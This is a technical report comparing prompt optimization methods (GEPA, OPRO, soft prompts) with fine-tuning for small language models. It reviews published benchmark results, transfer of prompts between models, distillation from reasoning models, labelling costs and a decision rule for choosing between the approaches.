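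GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five tasks while using an average of 3,936 scored attempts, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. This is strong evidence that prompt search needs fewer attempts, but weaker evidence that prompts can achieve more than training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts for this kind of training. GEPA also received written feedback, while GRPO learned only from scores. GRPO won on AIME 2025, but by less than two of the 30 problems.

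Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself. These prompts helped the two models about equally, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points and Qwen's by 9.6. GPT-4.1 mini's larger gain therefore came from the prompts it found in its own search. Those prompts may have been better, or may just have suited it better.

A search's settings can also favor one model over another. GEPA has an optional step that merges two successful prompts. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) calculates from the original results that this step raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 1.1 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues used the same merge settings for both models and suggest these were a poor choice for Qwen.

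### Can a small model improve its own prompt?

An earlier test suggested that small models could not do this at all. In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr used a simpler search method called OPRO, in which the model writing the instructions sees the 20 best so far with their scores, but no failed answers. In each of 100 rounds, each model wrote eight instructions to go at the start of its own answers to GSM8K problems.

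| Model | "Let's think step by step" (%) | With two worked examples added (%) | OPRO's best instruction (%) | OPRO compared with the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 | +5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 | −5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 | −11.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 | +5.6 |

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr concluded that small models, among which they counted Llama 2 70B, lack the ability to optimize their own prompts. But their results did not track model size. The smallest model gained as much as Gemini Pro, and Llama 2 70B lost the most. Llama 2 7B and 70B also ended up with the same instruction, "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems.

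Noise probably explains some of this. Each round scored the candidate instructions on 3.5% of the training problems, or about 258. At an accuracy of 30%, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the highest of several hundred scores is likely to be inflated by luck. The search also depended heavily on the instructions that people wrote for the writer. Across four versions of those instructions, Llama 2 13B's final score ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. A search could avoid ending below "Let's think step by step" by including that sentence among its candidates and testing the finalists on more problems.

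Other work also reports that small models have trouble writing prompts. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) found that OPRO worked better with a larger model, and PromptWizard's developers advise against using their method with models below 70 billion parameters. But Qwen3 8B succeeded with GEPA, so a small model can write useful prompts. Qwen3 is a newer model, GEPA gives it more information, and its starting prompts left more room for improvement, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

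### A broader test

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, compared GEPA and two other methods on three small open models and five tasks, with five runs of each. These are GEPA's gains over its own starting prompts:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch (finding the name between two others in a list) | +12.5 | +7.4 | +22.2 |
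| IFBench | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| MATH-500 | −0.2 | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| HotpotQA | −1.5 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| AppWorld (tasks that involve using apps) | +0.5 | +1.7 | −1.9 |

GEPA does little for any of these models outside MiddleMatch. Its largest gain was on MiddleMatch, where it raised Ministral from 37.4% to 59.6%, but simply asking the model to solve the problem step by step gave 62.0%. Qwen3 8B did better with three randomly chosen worked examples (46.1%) than with GEPA's prompt (42.3%).

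The best of the three search methods significantly beat both simple prompts in five of the 15 combinations of model and task, but in none with Qwen3 8B. Even this overstates the benefit of search, since a user would have to know in advance which method to choose.

By contrast, GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA with the same Qwen model in the original experiments. The most likely reasons are differences in the surrounding system and the starting prompt, since the original system had to plan its own searches from one-line instructions.

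Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of size by running GEPA and one of the other methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. On MiddleMatch, both methods beat step-by-step prompting at every size, with particularly large gains for the biggest model. On IFBench, both methods matched step-by-step prompting at 235 billion parameters and did worse at smaller sizes. On MATH-500 and HotpotQA, neither method gave reliable gains, and some improvements at small sizes vanished or reversed in larger models. These results give no evidence that search helps small models catch up with large ones.

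Using a larger model to write the prompts did not reliably help either. Prompts from a 32-billion-parameter model were usually better than those from an 8-billion-parameter model on IFBench and MiddleMatch, but could be worse on MATH-500 and HotpotQA. Instructions written by GPT-4o helped Llama 3.1 8B in the Strategy-Induct experiments. A stronger writer can therefore help, but a user still has to check that it does.

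### What the searched prompts change

Search seems to work best when a model keeps making the same kind of mistake. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each failure and then measured how varied the descriptions were. Search helped less when the failures were more varied (a correlation of −0.5). A single new rule can correct many answers at once in MiddleMatch, which uses one fixed question template, but not in competition mathematics.

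The repeated mistake is often in the form of the answer. On HotpotQA, Ministral gave long answers that contained the right name but failed an exact-match test, and the prompts found by search told it to answer only what the question asked. On MATH-500, Gemma often left out the box around its final answer, and the new prompts required it. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a language model to extract the final answers, the gains from search shrank substantially. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, largely by making it write only the boxed answer in the expected notation.

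These gains are useful to anyone whose software needs a particular format, but they do not make the model better at mathematics. As in the earlier tests of answer extraction, a scoring program that accepted more answer formats could have produced many of these gains without a new prompt.

### Routing queries with seven small models

Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested a task where the answer format matters a great deal. The model reads a user's query and returns one of four labels: law, finance, healthcare, or a label that rejects the query as unsafe or off topic. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid queries, a, and on queries that the model should reject, b:

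score = 2ab/(a + b).

They compared a plain prompt with three alternatives. The first was a fixed template from DSPy, a programming framework that builds prompts from a short description of a task's inputs and outputs. The second added worked examples chosen by search. The third was GEPA, which started from the prompt with examples and used GPT-5.4 to write new prompts.

| Model | Plain prompt | DSPy template | Searched examples | GEPA |
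|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.4 | 20.2 | **67.8** | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | **90.6** | 80.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | **93.0** | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.8 | 89.7 | **94.2** | 89.9 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 54.3 | **83.1** | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 78.0 | **90.9** | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.6 | 93.6 | **95.7** | 95.6 |

GEPA was not the best method for any of the seven models, even though a much stronger model wrote its prompts. The largest gain, 28.8 points for Granite 4 Tiny, came from the DSPy template, which involves no search. The plain prompt remained best for Qwen3.5 4B and 2B, and examples found by search lowered the 2B model's score by 20 points.

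The searches were small, which may explain some of the losses. GEPA had 30 validation queries, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 5.5 points. Šléher and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

Granite's gain involves a trade-off that the combined score partly hides. With the plain prompt, Granite rejected too many queries, so it handled only 37.3% of valid queries correctly but 99.8% of those it should reject. The template changed these figures to 90.9% and 76.5%. Their ordinary average rises by only 15 points, about half as much as their harmonic mean. On the five sets of unsafe queries, Granite let through 13.9% with the template, up from 0.04%. That may be too many for a router meant to protect other systems.

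Šléher and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 9B, with examples found by search, comes within 0.3 points of Gemma 3 27B, the best model with a plain prompt. But Qwen was already within 1.5 points before the search, and nobody optimized Gemma's prompt. A fair test of whether search closes the gap would have to optimize both models' prompts.

### Moving a prompt from one model to another

Karpo and Chernodub made that kind of comparison in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of correcting grammar in learners' essays with as few changes as possible. Their score, F₀.₅, combines precision P (the share of the model's corrections that are right) with recall R (the share of errors that it corrects), and gives precision more weight:

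F₀.₅ = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R).

One study started from a single hand-written prompt and tuned a separate version for each of four models. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed one change at a time, with occasional guidance from a researcher, and the study kept only changes that improved the score. It then tested every tuned prompt on every model. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 50.74 to 52.28 with its own tuned prompt, but was 23.64 with the prompt tuned for Gemini.

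Those last two figures are not directly comparable, because Qwen corrected 5 sentences at a time with its own prompt and 15 at a time with Gemini's. The next table therefore compares each score with the original prompt's score at the same batch size.

| Prompt tuned on | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −6.3 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
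| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −24.9 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +3.8 |

The prompt tuned on the small model helps all four models, while the prompts tuned on the commercial models all harm the small one. In GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini also gained from prompts written by and for Qwen3 8B. A prompt that works on a small model may therefore be safer to reuse than one that works on a large model, though two experiments with Qwen models are weak evidence for a general rule.

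With the prompt tuned for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B's recall drops from 24.8% to 6.8% while its precision stays above 60%, so it now corrects almost nothing. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 53% of errors but made many unnecessary changes, and its tuned prompt restricts what it may change. Qwen3-8B already made few changes, so it probably needed a prompt that encouraged more.

Transfer between other models is also unreliable. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that prompts GEPA tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 were seldom the best for other models, and that hand-written step-by-step prompts beat them on both tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the published percentages are consistent with tests of only about 36 questions, so small differences between prompts mean little.

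Better prompts widened the gap between weak and strong models in the grammar study. On the final test set, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 56 with a one-line prompt. With detailed instructions, examples, batches of sentences and tuning, Qwen reached 68.8 and Gemini 78.3. Tuning, the last step, added only 1.2 points to Qwen's score. *PRIME* (2026) found the reverse on algorithmic tasks, where optimized prompts helped models of all sizes and brought Gemma 3 12B (88.2%) close to Gemma 3 27B (89.5%). Scores that high leave little room for improvement, which may account for part of the narrowing.

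### Soft prompts

The methods so far search among prompts made of words. A language model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of such vectors that training adjusts directly while the model's weights stay fixed. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) calls this method continuous prompt tuning. The vectors don't have to match real words, so training can find inputs that no written prompt could produce.

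If P stands for the trained vectors, x for a question and y for its right answer, training looks for the P that minimizes

−Σ ln q(y | P, x),

where q is the probability that the model gives to y, and the sum runs over the training examples. A soft prompt of 100 vectors with 4,096 numbers each holds about 410,000 numbers, a tiny fraction of the billions in the model. Like fine-tuning, the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an open model provides.

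In early work, soft prompts also did much better on larger models. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant trained soft prompts for Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE. The prompts fell well short of full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as size increased and closed at 11 billion parameters. Small models therefore seemed harder to steer through their input even when the prompt was not written by a person.

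Later work showed that this threshold depended partly on the technique. *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) started from a soft prompt already trained on other tasks, and matched or beat full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE at every T5 size. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) added trained vectors at every layer of the model as well as at the input, and came close to full fine-tuning on models from about 300 million to 10 billion parameters. Both papers tested mainly language-understanding tasks with short answers, so their results are little evidence of how well these methods work for long chains of reasoning.

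*P-Tuning v2* uses vectors at every layer, which influence the model's calculations much more directly than a written prompt can, so its success does not mean that better wording would achieve the same. Such vectors also seem to have limits, since prefix tuning, a closely related method, did not raise models above chance in Snell and colleagues' MMLU experiments.

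## When is fine-tuning a small model better than prompting it?

Fine-tuning usually beats prompting when a small model does badly on a narrow, stable task even with a good prompt, and there are enough reliable examples to train on. When the model already does well, fine-tuning often lowers its score. Many published studies compare a fine-tuned small model with a prompted large one, which helps a user choose between the two but does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

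### What fine-tuning changes

A prompt has to define the task in every request, while fine-tuning stores that definition in the weights. Fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of error as training a soft prompt, but it can change the calculations at every layer instead of only the input. The model can therefore learn an output format, a set of rules or a better way of doing the task.

Small models should benefit most from shorter instructions, since they lose track of long lists of rules sooner than large models. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a system at Preply, an online language-tutoring company, that marks the grammar in what learners say during lessons. Given "Yesterday I go home", for example, it might pick out "I go", label it as a wrong use of the past tense and explain the mistake. The pilot version used GPT-5.4 with a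 3,810-token prompt that explained 34 grammar concepts. The final version uses a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B with a 375-token prompt that gives little more than the concepts' names and the output format.

They tested both on 2,977 human-annotated learner utterances. In the scores below, an annotation counts as correct only if the concept, the exact words and the verdict all match.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
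|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, tuned | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, untuned | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, tuned on GPT-5.4's raw labels | 52.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, tuned on improved data | 82.6 | 80.9 |

The tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model beats both GPT models, but only when trained on the improved data. When trained on the pilot's raw labels, it found far fewer annotations than GPT-5.4. Celikik and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 check 100,000 pilot records one at a time, with hints from a conventional grammar-analysis program, while another program rejected invalid annotations. They also had GPT-5.4 write 90,000 artificial records with more rare concepts and more mistakes. Together these steps raised recall by 40 points. Tuning a small model on a large model's unchecked answers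 may therefore produce a model that performs worse than the large one.

### Tuned small models against prompted large ones

Small models have also beaten large ones at relation extraction, which means naming the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, using three mixes of training data and two prompt styles, for 30 tuned versions in total. The scores below are averages over seven general datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

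| Model | Examples in the prompt | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 2 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 66.2 |

The tuned models were trained on up to 200,000 labelled examples, while the commercial models were given none. GPT-5.4 also answered without reasoning first, which is its default setting. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Christou and Tsoumakas also trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-base on each dataset. This older 125-million-parameter model, which picks a label instead of writing text, averaged 82.6%, so the advantage seems to come from the labelled data and not from anything special about small language models.

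The tuned models partly learned how a particular annotator labels. On fiction passages labelled by GPT-4o, the best tuned model in Christou and Tsoumakas's main comparison scored 74.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.4%. GPT-4o had used 90 labels that were not on the intended list. When the researchers treated those as "no relation", the scores were 75.7% and 44.0%, which narrowed the gap by a quarter. Learning an annotator's habits is useful if the user wants exactly those labels, but it does not mean the small model understands fiction better.

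*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured-output tool, built for the business software company ServiceNow, that turns a written request into an automated workflow. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B, which is slightly above the 10-billion-parameter cutoff for a small model, on about 2,300 workflow outlines and 7,000 examples of filling in a step's details. They scored each generated workflow by how closely its tree of steps matched a reference.

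On complete workflows, the tuned model outscored the best prompted models by 7.2% on requests from expert users and by 12.4% on workflows from ten customers whose data it had not seen. The prompted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received detailed prompts that averaged about 6,000 tokens for outlines and 3,700 for step details. Weak prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the prompted models all date from 2025 or earlier.

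The tuned model scored lower than Gemini (63.8 versus 70.0) on the expert users' requests that involved loops, parallel branches or error handling. It often left out a step that a loop depends on, such as looking up the records to loop over. It did better than Gemini on steps that the request only implied (65.1 versus 57.6). The people who labelled the training data had instructions to include such steps.

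### The same small model, tuned and prompted

To isolate the effect of tuning, write

T = S(tuned model) − S(same model, untuned, with a good prompt).

T is very large for the grammar system, where fine-tuning raises Qwen3.5-4B's recall from 10.7% to 78.9%. Formatting errors explain only a small part of this gain. At most 32.8% of the untuned model's outputs were unreadable, so even if those had been as good as the rest, recall would have been about 16%. But Celikik and colleagues don't report trying to find a prompt that suits the untuned models, so T may be too high. In a similar comparison in the workflow study, an instruction-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B with the detailed prompts did poorly on both test sets. However, the fine-tuned version started from the base model, so the two differ in more than training on the workflow data.

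The closest comparison comes from *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026). Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Kajitsuka et al. fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the teachers' worked solutions and gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows three tasks for which each training set had at most 150 problems. Each cell gives the accuracy before fine-tuning and the average accuracy afterwards across four teachers.

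| Qwen2.5 model | Multi-step arithmetic (%) | Counting objects (%) | Ambiguous pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27 → 73 | 48 → 41 | 29 → 46 |
| 1.5B | 67 → 81 | 56 → 50 | 51 → 55 |
| 3B | 90 → 91 | 62 → 49 | 61 → 71 |
| 7B | 95 → 85 | 82 → 51 | 75 → 83 |

Averaged over the three tasks, tuning raised the smallest model's score by 18 points and lowered the largest model's by 11. Starting scores matter a great deal, since in arithmetic the 0.5-billion-parameter model could gain at most 73 points and the 7-billion one at most 5. Starting scores don't explain everything, because tuning lowered the average counting score at every size. All four models ended up between 41% and 51% on that task, so something about the training probably held them back. Each test had about 100 questions and Kajitsuka and colleagues trained each version once, so differences of a few points mean little.

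They also propose predicting whether tuning will help by giving the teachers and the students the same few-shot prompt and comparing their average scores. On 15 tasks where the teachers led by more than 30 points, tuning improved every student on 11 tasks with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. On the three tasks in the table, where the lead was between 20 and 30 points, no pair of teachers gave such consistent gains. On mathematics, the lead was also below 30 points, and tuning made most students worse. The threshold comes from one family of students, but the logic applies more widely, because a large lead shows that the task is learnable and that the small model has not yet learned it.

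### Examples in the prompt of a tuned model

Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting can also work together. Christou and Tsoumakas tuned each model once on prompts with no examples and once on prompts with two, then tested each version on the same kind of prompt. The two-example version of SmolLM2-360M scored 14 to 21 points higher than the zero-example version, depending on the training data. For the three 3-billion-parameter models, the average gain was under 2 points, excluding two runs that had failed for other reasons.

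This looks like a case of examples teaching the smallest models the most, but a further test shows otherwise. Let F(t, p) be the score of a model tuned with t examples in each prompt and tested with p. The gain then splits into two parts:

F(2,2) − F(0,0) = [F(2,0) − F(0,0)] + [F(2,2) − F(2,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of examples in the training prompts, and the second is the effect of examples in the test prompt.

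| Models | F(0,0) | F(2,0) | F(2,2) | Effect in training | Effect in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 64.7 | 37.3 | 77.8 | −27.4 | +40.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | 81.7 | 67.9 | 82.3 | −13.8 | +14.3 |

Training with examples made the models depend on them. When SmolLM2-360M was tuned on its general training data and tested without examples, it scored 52.7% if its training had also left them out and 24.0% if its training had included them. The calculation leaves out F(0,2), the score of a model tuned without examples and tested with them, so it cannot show whether examples would have helped that model.

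Tuned models seem to do best with the prompt format they were trained on. Listing the allowed labels in the prompt, which should help an untuned model, lowered the tuned models' F1 by 3.2 points on average and by 4.7 points for those under 1 billion parameters. Users should therefore choose the prompt before training and keep it afterwards.

### How many labelled examples does it take?

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) tested how many labelled examples a tuned small model needs to outperform a prompted larger one. The tuned models were BERT and RoBERTa, which assign a label and have far fewer parameters than most small open models. The prompted models included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

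Because results vary from run to run, they report two break-even points. At the first, the tuned model is better on average. At the second, it is better even after an unlucky run, which they define as

μ(tuned) − σ(tuned) > μ(prompted) + σ(prompted),

where μ is the average score over repeated runs and σ is its standard deviation. Each cell below gives the first point and then the second, for the best model of each kind.

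| Task | Possible answers | Against zero-shot prompts | Against few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350, 900 | 9,000, 20,000 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350, 500 | 375, 700 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350, 700 | 500, never |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250, 6,000 | 5,000, never |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40, 60 | 300, 800 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 30, 50 | 250, 600 |
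| Voice commands (SNIPS) | 7 | 30, 40 | 50, never |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40, 40 | 50, 100 |

"Never" means that even the full dataset was not enough. Pecher and colleagues report that about 100 examples are needed on average, but that average includes all the models they tried. Against the best prompted model, the median in the table is about 200 examples for zero-shot prompts and 340 for few-shot ones. The variation between tasks matters more than either median, since yes-or-no tasks take roughly ten times as many examples as sorting text into topics. Pecher and colleagues also developed one prompt on Mistral 7B and used it for every model, so the other prompted models might have done better with prompts of their own.

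For small open models, the break-even point may be much lower. Pecher and colleagues also tuned Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B with LoRA, and found that the models scored nearly as well with ten labelled examples as with the full dataset. These models already follow instructions, so a few examples may be enough to teach them the labels and the format.

These figures apply to classification with models from 2024 and earlier. The number of examples that fine-tuning needs rises as prompted models improve and falls as small models improve. The more recent systems don't show what that number is now. Preply used about 187,000 records and ServiceNow about 9,300 examples, and both amounts were enough, but fewer might have been too.

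### What LoRA costs

Fine-tuning a small model can take less than a day on one consumer graphics card. Christou and Tsoumakas used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at four bits each. They trained only 2.4% to 3.9% as many parameters as each model has. On a single RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory, a run with up to 200,000 examples took about 16 hours for models under 1 billion parameters and up to 22 hours for those with 3 billion.

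Labels cost much more. In *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026), a team at Walmart estimated the cost of labelling its survey responses at $11,000. The data came to 30,000 responses for training and validation, or about 37 cents each. The number of requests at which tuning pays for itself is

N = (n × c_label + c_train) / (c_large − c_small),

where n is the number of labelled examples, c_label is the cost of one label, c_train is the cost of training, and c_large and c_small are the costs of one request to the large and the small model.

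Suppose a large model costs $0.004 per request (4,000 tokens at $1 per million), and a small model costs 6.2% as much, the ratio that Celikik and colleagues estimated for their system. Suppose also that a graphics card rents for $0.50 an hour. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples takes about seven minutes. The table allows for ten training runs to try different settings.

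| Labelled examples | Labelling | Ten LoRA runs | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $37 | $0.06 | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | $367 | $0.55 | 98,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,667 | $5.50 | 979,000 |

Training makes up less than 0.2% of the initial cost in each row, so using a smaller model or fewer runs would barely reduce that cost. Using a large model to write the labels would save much more, as long as someone checks them.

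The table leaves out staff time and assumes the small model is busy. A rented card that runs all month costs $365 whether or not anyone uses it, and the same money buys about 91,000 requests to the large model. Below that monthly volume, tuning saves money only if the small model runs on hardware the user already has, or on a server that charges by the request.

Compared with prompting the same small model, fine-tuning mainly shortens the input. Cutting a prompt from 3,810 to 375 tokens removes about 90% of the text the model must process before it answers. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) gives this reduction as a reason for fine-tuning a small model to write workflow code. The saving may be smaller in practice on servers that store the processed form of a repeated prompt, since they already avoid some of this work.

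### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

Many developers tune small models on a reasoning model's worked solutions, which can run to thousands of tokens and often include checks and changes of approach. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that this works better for larger models than for smaller ones. They tuned each model on either long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, or short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, and averaged its scores over five mathematics tests.

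| Student | Tuned on long solutions (%) | Tuned on short solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama models showed the same change of direction between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the differences near that point are small. Two of the five tests are short, with 30 and 40 problems, so one more right answer on either raises the average by at least half a point. The overall trend is much larger than that.

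The table compares two ways of tuning but leaves out the untuned models' scores. Kajitsuka and colleagues added those scores, using the same training data, and found that most of the Qwen2.5 students did better before either kind of tuning. Tuning on the short solutions therefore hurt most of these models, though less than the other kind of tuning did.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a flaw in Li and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing long and short solutions in a ratio of 1 to 4. The mixed training had updated the weights only a tenth as often as the training it was compared with. The mixture's advantage disappeared when a 7-billion-parameter student received the same number of updates on one teacher's solutions alone.

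Training on more data recovers some of the lost accuracy. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and averaged the models' accuracy over three mathematics tests.

| Model | Untuned (%) | What happened after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 11% after 220,000 solutions |
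| Gemma 3 1B | 24 | About 6% after 8,000, and 15% after 220,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not given here | Slightly above its untuned score after 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50 | 45% after 8,000, and 66% after 32,000 |

Luo and colleagues argue that the models learn the style of long reasoning before its substance. After fine-tuning on 8,000 solutions, the share of Qwen answers that included self-checking rose from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models those answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. On plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5 7B's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy fell sharply.

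Longer answers have more steps, so they give a weak model more chances to make an error. Self-checking is meant to catch these errors, but the tuned models often repeated themselves and made similar mistakes again. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) treats it as established that small students learn better from short solutions and do not always gain from the strongest teacher.

Still, a weaker teacher is not the safer choice in general. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that when tuning helped at all and the teachers differed a lot in ability, the stronger teacher produced equally good or better students. Much of its advantage came from solving more training problems. On a task about closing brackets, the stronger of two teachers solved 90 training problems and the weaker one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When the students were trained only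 on problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.3 points.

### What tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can make a model lose skills it had before. Kajitsuka and colleagues list forgetting as one possible reason for the worse mathematics scores, along with unfamiliar style and solutions worse than those the model had first learned from. They did not separate these causes, but training with fewer weight updates did less harm, which is consistent with the weights having moved too far from a good starting point. LoRA offers some protection because it freezes the original weights. Removing the added matrices restores the old model exactly, and a user can keep a separate set for each task.

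Overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, is harder to see. The usual safeguard is to stop training when the error on held-out examples stops falling, but that error does not always reveal serious failures. Celikik and colleagues also tuned the older Qwen3-0.6B in much the same way as Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its held-out error fell smoothly, yet 57.4% of its outputs on the main test were unreadable, compared with 0.03% for the newer model. Held-out error measures how well a model predicts each token when all the earlier tokens are correct, but in use the model has to build on its own output.

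Fine-tuning also ties a model to the labeling rules in its training data. On 200 artificial utterances whose labels followed different rules about where a marked phrase begins and ends, the tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model still recognized the concepts (93.5% F1, compared with 92.6% on the main test), but its score for marking the exact words dropped from 87.6% to 62.9%. The score dropped because the model kept to the rules it had learned, not because it had become worse at grammar. Someone could try to fix this in a prompted model by rewriting a sentence of the instructions, while a tuned model may need new data and another round of training.

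Fine-tuned models seem to handle new names more easily than a new kind of request. ServiceNow's tuned model had a larger lead on customers whose step and table names were new to it, probably because a search system supplied those names in the prompt. Its lead was smaller on requests from expert users, who wrote about unfinished workflows, while most of the training examples described complete ones.

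Training a model on several tasks at once makes it more general but slightly lowers its scores. Christou and Tsoumakas found that models trained on both general and literary text scored two to three points below models trained on only one. But one 3-billion-parameter model, trained on seven general datasets without examples in the prompt, used labels from the wrong dataset and scored only 27.7%.

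### A decision rule

Before considering fine-tuning, a user should test the small model fairly, with the right chat template, a clear answer format, a few worked examples, and a scoring program that can read the answers. The user should then try the same prompt on a strong large model. The numbers in the table below are rough because each comes from only one or two of the studies above.

| | Keep prompting | Fine-tune |
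|---|---|---|
| Task stability | The rules or the output format change often | They will stay the same for months |
| Starting score | The small model is within 20 points of the large one | It trails by more than 30 points |
| Labelled data | Fewer than about 50 examples | A few hundred for sorting text into topics, and up to several thousand for hard yes-or-no questions |
| Request volume | Below the break-even number | Well above it |
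| Need for generality | One model has to handle many kinds of request | The model does one task, or can switch between LoRA adapters |

Stability and the starting score matter most, because the other conditions cannot make up for a problem with either. If the rules change every month, the labels go out of date before they justify the work of making them. If the small model is already close to the large one, tuning is as likely to harm it as to help. Between 20 and 30 points, a trial with about a hundred examples takes little effort and is more informative than any general rule. Volume matters only when the alternative is a paid large model. Someone who has to run a small model anyway, for privacy or because there is no internet connection, can ignore volume.

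Someone should check a sample of the large model's answers before they are used as training data. Short solutions are safer for training models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer. The tuned model should replace the prompted one only if it scores higher, by more than the sampling error, on fresh examples, including some that differ from the training data in the ways that real requests will.

A user can also combine a fine-tuned small model with a prompted large one. Mathur and colleagues tuned RoBERTa to sort survey responses into 16 topics and sent a response to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 50%. RoBERTa alone had an F1 of 96% and GPT-3.5 alone reached 83% at best, but together they reached 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of sending every response to GPT-3.5. The models are old, but the method works with any small model that gives a usable measure of its confidence.

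## How should a safety evaluator test what a small open model can do?

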